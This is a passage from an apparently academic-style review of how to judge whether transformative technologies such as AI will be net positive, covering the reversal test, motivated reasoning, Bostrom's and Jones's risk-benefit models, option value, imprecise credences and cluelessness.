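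*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks changing something in one direction would be bad, they should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If that also seems bad, they need to explain why the current level is the best one.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test to technologies that would make people more intelligent. Suppose someone opposes a safe gene therapy that would slightly raise everyone's intelligence. They would presumably also oppose slightly lowering it, so they need a reason to think today's level is ideal. They might say that evolution has found the best balance, or that society would struggle to adjust.

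To check whether such reasons drive the objection, Bostrom and Ord add a second step. Imagine a poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It would damage everyone's brain slightly, so people take the gene therapy, which exactly cancels the damage. Years later, the poison is about to disappear by itself, which will leave everyone more intelligent than people are today. Hardly anyone would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Someone who would welcome this change but opposes the same therapy when there is no poison may be defending the status quo for its own sake.

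The therapy in the example is safe by assumption, so the example can show that people undervalue the world a technology would create, but not that they exaggerate the danger of the transition to it. Someone who opposes a new technology because its effects are uncertain and hard to reverse has given a good answer to the test. For many technologies that could transform society, the danger of the transition is the main point of dispute.

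The test is more useful for questions of degree. Some of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were more hopeful about the current pace of progress than about a faster or slower one. Competition and the supply of computer chips set that pace, and neither tended to push it toward the best one. Those researchers may have a good reason for their answer, but the test suggests they should be able to give it.

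### Money, status and selection

Developers have reasons to think well of what they build. Their wealth may depend on its success, and they would not want to believe that their life's work is harmful. Medicine offers some evidence about the influence of money. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. Bias may not explain all of this difference, since companies may choose to test products that are likely to work.

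Critics of technology can have money and status at stake too. Someone paid to study catastrophes will find it easier to raise funds if catastrophe seems likely. Danaher notes that optimism about technology is common in industry and policy, while academics tend to treat it with suspicion. Sounding hopeful may therefore make an academic look naive, while a company's share price may fall if its executives sound worried.

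Selection can make the two groups' views differ even if nobody's incentives affect their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that this belief also makes disaster seem more plausible. They think that stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. They also suspect that forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

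A simple calculation shows how large the effect of selection could be. Suppose people's estimates of the chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe follow a lognormal distribution, with a median of 1% and about two-thirds of estimates between 0.2% and 5%. If the most worried 5% of people become catastrophe researchers, their median estimate will be about 23%. If the least worried 5% become developers, theirs will be about 0.04%. The medians differ by a factor of more than 500, although nobody has changed their mind and neither group has any special evidence. Real careers depend on much more than this belief, so the actual effect should be smaller.

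Selection for worry doesn't explain all the survey results. It can't easily explain why the AI researchers who had hardly thought about the dangers were as worried as their colleagues. The superforecasters' low estimates are also hard to reconcile with the idea that most of them took up forecasting because they were alarmed. Selection is a much better explanation for the high estimates at the summit on existential risk.

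### Is optimism justified because it is useful?

Danaher thinks the most serious objection to optimism about future technology is that it is irrational, because it depends on facts about the future that nobody can know. Michael Keary, for example, criticises climate models that assume smooth progress in energy technology, because past progress came in bursts and often depended on luck. Other critics compare optimism about technology to religious faith. The philosopher Alexander Wilson says optimists must implicitly believe that the future will somehow reach back and reward them for being hopeful.

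Danaher calls this objection "in a sense, unassailable", but points out that it applies equally to pessimists, who can't know the future either. He bases optimism on what people can do instead of on a prediction, adapting an idea from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. He argues that it is reasonable to believe technology could help good prevail, that whether it does depends partly on collective effort, and that believing we can succeed makes us more likely to make the effort. He concludes that we should cultivate that belief and act on it.

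Psychologists can test the third claim, at least for individuals. Danaher cites research in which people with positive beliefs about their relationships or illnesses tended to do better. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some people may have been optimistic because their relationships were already going well.

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, assigned optimism at random. In one experiment, 310 people looked for the character Waldo in 12 crowded pictures. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that they would probably do better than 75% of people, and told the rest that they would probably be in the bottom 25%. The optimistic group searched for longer, an average of 15.0 minutes compared with 12.4 (0.31 standard deviations). But they found Waldo an average of 5.57 times, compared with 5.29 for the other group. That difference,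 0.11 standard deviations, could easily be chance. Another 101 people guessed that the optimistic group would find him 8.14 times on average and the other group 6.08.

Optimism made no measurable difference to scores on a mathematics test. Among 109 students, the optimistic group got 54.4% of the answers right and the other group got 54.0%, while people guessing the results expected a gap of about 29 percentage points. The experimental tasks lasted only minutes, and persistence may matter more in a project that takes decades. Still, the experiments suggest that people overestimate how much optimism helps.

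Even a large benefit from optimism would justify only a little extra confidence. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of turning out well, and widespread optimism would inspire enough effort to raise that to 65%. An optimist who knows this can reasonably put the chance at 65%, because optimism helps raise it to that level, but not at 95%, however inspiring that belief would be.

Optimism can also do harm. Tenney and colleagues cite evidence that too much of it weakens people's motivation to protect themselves. Fear can be useful too, as when warnings about the ozone layer led governments to restrict CFCs. If usefulness justified beliefs, someone could defend pessimism about CFCs in the same way as optimism about them, even though the two can't both be accurate.

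In other experiments by Tenney and colleagues, participants recommended more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making it. That seems sensible. A surgeon in the middle of an operation may benefit from confidence, but a patient deciding whether to have the operation needs the true odds. A society deciding whether to build a technology needs them too.

Danaher's modest optimism survives most of these objections because it requires little confidence. Someone can believe a good outcome is possible, and work hard for it, while giving it only a 30% chance. But their optimism is then a commitment to act, not a reason to think the technology will be net positive.

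### What follows from a motive

A person's motive for believing something doesn't show that the belief is false. A developer who wants a reactor to be safe may have built a safe reactor, and a campaigner who needs donations may be warning about a real danger. The physicists who calculated that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the air were eager to build one, but others could check their calculation, so their motives hardly matter.

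We should learn less from someone's opinion alone if they have a motive for holding it. Suppose we think a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its developer would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe, and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. Hearing the developer call it safe should raise our estimate that it is safe from 50% to only 54%. If an independent tester would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe, and 20% of the time if it were dangerous, hearing the tester call it safe should instead raise our estimate to 82%.

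The correction moves us back towards what we believed before we heard the opinion, but not past it. The developer's assurance isn't evidence of danger, because even this developer is slightly more likely to give it when the system is safe. An admission against interest deserves more weight. If the same developer calls the system dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 50% to 80%. Similarly, we should pay particular attention when someone who has spent years warning about a technology says that a new version is safe.

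Knowing about a bias doesn't seem to remove it. When Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues told students about the bias in the court case, the students expected it in their opponents but didn't correct it in themselves. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In an experiment with 49 pairs, this reduced the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

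Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston got a similar result in 1984 with students who had strong views on the death penalty. Students told to be fair and unbiased still rated research more highly when it supported their side. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told students to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

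Committing to a test in advance also seems to help. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would measure, only 2 of 25 did. Researchers could no longer choose the most flattering outcome after seeing the data, though other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

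Both sides of a dispute about technology could use the same safeguard. Before developers test a new AI system, they could publish which results would make them delay its release, and their critics could publish which results would make them less worried.

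## Models that weigh benefits against catastrophe

Developers need to decide how much risk a technology's benefits justify before they can say which test results would make them delay it. Several philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of this choice for advanced AI. The inputs are very uncertain, but we can still use the models to find which inputs matter most and how wrong our estimates of them could be without changing the conclusion.

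### Launching now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so even a dangerous launch might lengthen the average person's life.

In the simplest version, the only options are launching immediately and never launching. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

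(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This limit depends on how much longer people would live. If they could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those years were also twice as good as years today, it rises to 67%.

Uncertainty about the risk is easy to handle here because only the average matters, but uncertainty about the benefits is harder. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to 1,400-year lives and a 95% chance to no gain. Their average is 108 years, so they should accept a risk of up to 63%, even though they think the launch will almost certainly bring them no benefit.

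### Choosing when to launch

A society can also launch later, once researchers have made the technology safer. Waiting lowers the risk for those who survive until the launch, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and that safety work reduces the risk at a constant rate k. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

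(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

A life expectancy of 40 years gives an m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ is about 0.07%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes only eight months.

The table shows the best delay for two starting risks. In the columns with discounting, each year of life is worth 3% less than the one before it.

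| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 20% risk | 20% risk, discounted | 50% risk | 50% risk, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also favours one because the safety work is soon finished. Discounting favours caution because most of the benefit lies centuries away. With a 3% discount rate, the limit in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%. If people would live only 60 more years, it falls to 15%.

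Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work goes fastest once developers have a finished system to study. They then often do best to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it. In another version, developers don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it repeatedly. They do best to launch early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

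These calculations seem to overstate the harm of a short delay. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model's rate of 2.5% is about three times as high. Most people alive today are young enough to have decades left, but the model's constant death rate implies that many of them would die within a few years. If we use 0.8%, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 6%, and the eight-month delay becomes about 11 years. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best delay would be somewhat shorter than 11 years.

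### Who and what the model leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to that choice of priorities because policymakers may act on the half of the analysis that exists. He adds that many people care about what happens after their deaths, and that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

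Even a little concern for the future changes the results. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

The change is larger for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Individual deaths then no longer count against waiting, and the only reason not to wait is the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the same kind of calculation favours launching when the risk from AI falls to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these two kinds of extinction risk and finds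 that it can still be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent. People who value only their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Another commenter points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a small chance of immortality. If each of the last ten generations had taken a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving to the present.

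Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gains. If the launch goes well but only 1% of people get 1,400-year lives, while everyone else still gets 40, the average is 53.6 years. Launching therefore raises the average if the risk is below 25%, but 99% of people would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Even if everyone benefits equally, Bostrom notes that people who are old or ill have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and healthy.

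The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. A reader argued that almost everyone would reject a deal that was certain to kill 97% of people, and that a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

Several readers suggest that ordinary medical research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer to launch superintelligence and calculates its effect, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. The simple model also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including them would lower the acceptable risk.

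The simplest model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Bostrom replied to one critic that it isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and the paper states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the comparison with surgery will probably persuade more people than the disclaimer will.

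### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs extinction against economic growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should continue until

v = g/δ

where g is the yearly growth, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. One more year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v, so it is worth having only while v is below g/δ. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should stop when v reaches 10.

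As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With γ at 1, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have faced a 33% risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk.

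If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use AI at all. The answer changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up", and none of the methods discussed so far could reliably distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 2%.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at adoption. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for different benefits.

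| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption is worth little because wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, wellbeing is 6 units today and can never exceed 7. If living standards would otherwise stay the same, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of catastrophe of 1/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would bring half of that benefit anyway, which lowers the justifiable risk to 7.1%.

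This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because a life twice as long contains twice as many good years. This is why doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk so much, and why Bostrom's limits, which also depend on longer lives, are so high.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In one example with infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if it does. Jones counts future people, and with a constant birth rate, longer lives make the population grow faster. But the 91.2% figure comes from comparing a world with AI to one where death rates never improve. If later generations could adopt safer AI or find other treatments, refusing AI today would harm them much less, and the argument for taking such a large risk would mostly disappear.

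Jones acknowledges that he leaves out spending on safety, and that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10% of the population. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in the code had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

### When faster progress brings the end closer

Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that the historical case for faster progress ignores how humanity's history will end. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he draws humanity's wellbeing over time as a curve and treats the area under it as the value of the future.

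Suppose quality of life would be 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 in the next five periods, after which humanity ends. The total is 60. Now suppose a burst of progress puts humanity one period ahead, so that quality of life starts at 11. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, people gain a period at 15 and the total rises to 65. If humanity ends because of something people will invent, the end comes one period sooner and the total falls to 50, because people have skipped the period worth 10 and gained nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears less music.

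Historical evidence shows that life has improved, but it doesn't show whether faster progress brings humanity's end closer. Ord is comparing faster progress with slower progress, so his argument doesn't favour stagnation. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad, and he accepts that advancing some kinds ahead of others could help.

*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* replies with an argument from the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that growth may make humanity safer in the long run. A richer society can afford to spend more on safety, so it may get through a dangerous period sooner. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.5% a year until society is rich enough to remove it. The total risk is 39% if that takes 100 years and 22% if it takes 50. This argument works if the danger builds up with time. If the danger comes from each new invention instead, reaching the same inventions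 in half the time doesn't reduce the total risk.

### The value of waiting to learn

Adopting a technology immediately can be a mistake even if its expected value is positive. The French economist Claude Henry (1974) and, separately, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices that nobody can undo, such as building on wilderness. They showed that if people might learn more about the consequences later, keeping the choice open has value in itself. Economists call this *option value*, or quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

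Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being good, which is worth +10 in each of two periods, and a 40% chance of being bad, which is worth −10 in each. Once a society adopts it, there is no way back. Adopting it now has an expected value of

2 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = +4

If the society waits, it gets nothing in the first period. But suppose it learns by the second period whether the technology is good, and adopts it only if it is. The expected value is then

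0.6 × 10 = +6

so waiting is better, although adopting now has a positive expected value. If nobody could learn anything in the meantime, waiting would be worth only +2. The option value is the difference between +6 and +2, or 4 units.

The case for waiting depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the society could abandon a bad technology after one period, adopting now would be worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10, or +8, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the chance of learning in time whether the technology is good were below 50%. If a good technology were worth +15 per period instead of +10, adopting now would be worth +10 and waiting only +9.

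Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. For a new technology, people may learn mostly by using it. A small trial can then be the best choice. If the society in the example first adopts the technology for a tenth of its population, and this reveals the truth, the expected value is

0.6 × (1 + 10) − 0.4 × (1 + 1) = +5.8

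even if the trial itself can't be undone. That is nearly as good as learning for free. But the calculation assumes that a small trial can do only a tenth of the damage, which wouldn't be true of an engineered virus that could escape or an AI system that could copy itself.

### Gradual adoption and the cost of delay

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar ideas to a whole economy. In the model, sectors can adopt a new technology at different times, and society gradually learns how much harm misuse could do. The best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later.

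They find that faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly when the possible harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. This makes sense if adoption is hard to reverse. A hospital system that adopts early gets only the benefits of today's technology, but it may later be stuck with the harm that a much more powerful version can cause.

Companies left to themselves won't follow the best path if other people bear some of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favour slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

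Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a technology would have cured a disease, nobody can later compensate the people who died of it while others gathered evidence. Bostrom also lists ways a badly designed pause could increase the danger. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, computer chips might keep improving so that progress resumes with a sudden jump, or a temporary ban might become permanent. The option to launch later has little value if society is likely to lose it. The same is true of the option to stop later if companies will have come to depend on the technology.

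How much people learn during a delay matters more than how long it lasts. A one-year pause in which researchers test a finished system could be more useful than a ten-year pause in which they have nothing useful to study. Proponents of a delay should therefore say what people are likely to learn during it, and opponents should say how they would reverse course if the technology turned out to be harmful.

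### How wide a range of risks a verdict survives

The models can support a positive verdict without a precise estimate of the risk if every estimate someone finds plausible is below the limit. The table compares some of the limits with estimates from the 2022 tournament on extinction. The comparison is rough because those estimates cover the risk from AI by 2100, not the risk of one immediate launch. "Yes" means that adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

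| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | Superforecasters' median (0.38%) | AI experts' median (3%) | Most worried quarter of AI experts (12% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 1,400-year lives, no discounting | 97% | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 97% |
| Jones: 10% growth, 200-year lives, γ = 2 | 29% | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 29% |
| Bostrom: 60-year lives, 3% discounting | 15% | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 15% |
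| Jones: 10% growth only, γ = 2 | 4.9% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jones: 10% growth only, γ = 3 | 1.9% | Yes | No | No |

The answer in every row is "yes" if the risk is below 1% and "no" if it is 99%. In between, the answer depends mostly on whether AI would lengthen lives or only make people richer. Anyone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 20% must therefore take a view on which of these AI would do before they can get an answer from these models.

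People also can't estimate the risks and benefits separately because, as Jones points out, AI seems most likely to be dangerous when it is powerful enough to transform living standards. Suppose people will live another 40 years without AI, and there is a 50% chance that AI is powerful. Powerful AI has a 35% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives people 60 years of life, while weaker AI changes nothing. The average risk is 17.5% and the average benefit is 50 years, so multiplying the averages gives 0.825 × 50, or about 41 years, and the launch looks worthwhile. The correct calculation is 0.5 × 0.65 × 60 + 0.5 × 40, or 39.5 years, which is worse than not launching.

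A "yes" in the table also doesn't mean that society should adopt AI now. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, even a 0.38% risk could be too high to take immediately. If other threats have a 0.01% chance of causing extinction each year, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk from AI each year, the best choice for them is to wait about 13 years.

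## Whether holding low confidence is reasonable

Cost-benefit models can't produce a recommendation without an estimate of the risk, and many people would say they don't know what the risk is. That may be the most honest answer when there is little evidence. But people who say "I don't know" can be in quite different states of mind, and the difference matters when they have to decide what to do.

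### Three ways of not knowing

Suppose we ask three people whether a new technology will be net positive. Anna gives it a 50% chance. Ben can only narrow the chance to between 30% and 80%, so he has an *imprecise credence*, a belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of one number. Clara *suspends judgement* because she thinks the evidence doesn't favour any probability over any other.

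We can tell them apart by offering each a ticket that pays £100 if the technology turns out to be net positive. In the table, we assume that people trade only at prices that look fair or better at every probability in their range, and we treat Clara's range as 0% to 100%.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay for the ticket | £50 | £30 | £0 |
| Least they would sell it for | £50 | £80 | £100 |
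| Credence after evidence five times as likely if the technology is good | 83% | 68% to 95% | 0% to 100% |

Ben neither buys nor sells at prices between £30 and £80, whereas Anna is willing to buy at any price below £50 and sell at any price above it. Some philosophers say that suspending judgement just means assigning a probability of 50%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), others answer that someone who has really suspended judgement would refuse both sides of the bet.

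The bottom row shows a drawback of Clara's position. The evidence raises the low end of Ben's range from odds of 3 to 7 to odds of 15 to 7, or 68%. But multiplying zero by five still gives zero, and a probability of 100% can't rise, so Clara's range stays the same. No amount of ordinary evidence will move her, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. This led the philosopher Susanna Rinard to conclude that nobody should be in Clara's state. A slightly narrower range avoids the problem. If Clara started with 1% to 99%, three independent pieces of evidence as strong as this one would raise the bottom of her range to 56%.

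### The case for a range

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used *risk* for cases where people can measure the probabilities and *uncertainty* for cases where they can't. A champagne maker who knows what share of bottles burst each year can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Someone starting a new kind of business can't treat possible losses this way, and Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing such uncertainty. Keynes later listed "the obsolescence of a new invention" among the matters for which nobody can calculate a probability.

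Many people treat risk and uncertainty differently when they bet. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. Both choices make sense for someone who gives blue a range of probabilities from 0 to 2/3 and prefers known odds. They also make sense for someone who suspects the urn is rigged, so the choices don't prove that people think in ranges.

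The philosopher James Joyce argues that a range of probabilities is sometimes the right response to the evidence, even for someone with unlimited time and computing power. If the evidence fits many probabilities equally well, picking one adds information that the evidence doesn't contain. Joyce compares a person's beliefs to a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities the evidence allows. The person can be confident about whatever all the members agree on and is undecided about the rest.

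Defenders of using a single probability reply that the strength of someone's evidence already shows in how much they revise their estimate when they learn more, as with Keynes's two urns. This is true, but it doesn't explain why, before new evidence arrives, anyone should prefer to bet on the urn they know more about.

A range can be wide even when there is plenty of evidence, as can happen when two reliable witnesses flatly contradict each other. Similarly, someone who studies all the arguments about AI for years may end up with a range as wide as a newcomer's.

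### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences, however poor their evidence, because imprecise ones permit foolish choices. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10% and 80%. She cares only about money, and she knows that a bookmaker is about to offer her two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

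If p is the chance of rain, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which runs from +$12.50 to −$5 across her range. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which runs from −$7.50 to +$10. Neither is clearly good or bad, so a natural rule for ranges lets her refuse A and then refuse B. She then gets nothing, when she could have had a certain $5 by taking both. Someone with a precise credence would take at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%.

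Elga considers several ways out for the bettor. She could bet as if the chance were 45%, the middle of her range. But if the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 45%, it would be odd for it to support betting odds of exactly 45%. She could also plan to take B if she refuses A. Elga objects that B has the same payoffs whether or not anyone offered her A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

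Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and other philosophers pointed out that Elga had wrongly dismissed the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A woman who follows this rule can see that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B and get nothing, whereas if she accepts A, she will also accept B and get $5. She therefore accepts both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded the point but noted that the same rule sometimes tells people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

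Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) finds Elga's assumptions about rational choice too strong. Sarah Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) even counts choices over time as evidence for probability ranges. Someone torn between two bets may be like someone torn between two duties, who can reasonably choose either and later change their mind.

Elga's example gives people with imprecise credences a good reason to consider related choices together. A government that is unsure about a technology might reject one measure that helps only if things go well and another that helps only if they go badly, even though adopting both would be certain to help. The example is less convincing as a proof that everyone needs a precise credence, since a good decision rule can rule out rejecting both measures without requiring one.

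Ranges have another odd consequence, called *dilation*. Suppose a friend knows whether a claim X is true, and you know nothing about it. Your friend takes a fair coin, writes the true statement ("X" or "not X") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the markings that show which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with "X" facing up. Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if it is false. Your range for X is 0% to 100%, so your range for heads is too. Seeing the coin has made you less sure how it landed, and the same would have happened if "not X" had landed face up. Defenders of ranges answer that each member of Joyce's committee has reasoned correctly. For example, a member who was sure of X has learned that the coin landed heads.

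### When nobody can foresee the consequences

People who judge actions by their consequences face a deeper kind of ignorance, because most consequences lie too far ahead to foresee. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. This looks obviously good, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that if we must add up all the effects of an act, we have no idea which acts are best, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*.

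*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) shows how easily an act can have effects we can't foresee. Suppose you help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both your journeys, which delays or speeds up other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which child is born. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, then depends on your decision to help.

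These distant effects won't fade or cancel out. If an act has a million later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average. That could easily outweigh the good of helping someone across a road.

But Greaves argues that we can still tell which act has the higher expected value. Helping the woman might cause a tyrant to be born, but so might leaving her. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation and only the foreseeable benefit of helping remains. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Greaves replies that the principle is reasonable here because the two possibilities mirror each other exactly.

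In what Greaves calls *complex* cases, we have reasons to expect large long-run effects, both good and bad, and don't know how to weigh them. Giving people malaria nets saves lives, and it may also affect population size, economic growth and government health spending. There are arguments that each of these effects will be good in the long run and arguments that it will be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the line between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks.

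A small improvement to one of two options, such as an extra £1, can show whether they have the same expected value or we are clueless about which is better. If their expected values are equal, the extra £1 makes that option better, but if we are clueless, we still don't know which is better.

A transformative technology looks like a complex case, because we have specific reasons for both hope and fear and no grounds for assuming that they balance. AI, for example, might speed up both the discovery of vaccines and the design of biological weapons, and it might help a democracy correct its mistakes or help a dictator keep power.

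In 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni extended the argument to outcomes nobody has thought of. To compare two actions by their total consequences, we would have to account for possibilities we can't list or can describe only vaguely. DiGiovanni thinks a precise guess about the combined value of these possibilities would be arbitrary. If we use a range instead, it will usually be wide enough to include both positive and negative differences between the two actions. Someone who cares equally about everyone affected, however far in the future, would then have no reason based on total consequences to prefer any action to any other.

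A 2026 forum post, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (also the title of a paper by Elga), rejects this conclusion because it depends on imprecise credences. Someone who accepts imprecise credences can reply that DiGiovanni's argument applies only to very broad comparisons. Whether a technology will be net positive for people alive over the next 50 years depends on far fewer unknown effects than whether it will be net positive for everyone who will ever live. *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (Cowen 2006) argues that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even if we are extremely unsure about the long run. But if all effects count, however far in the future, both people who want to build a technology and people who want to stop it lose their grounds for confidence.

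### Cowen, Alexander and the starship

Cowen's blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) uses radical uncertainty to argue for going ahead with AI. It begins by claiming that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble, physically safe and without any truly radical technological change. Cowen expected AI to end that. He wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either.

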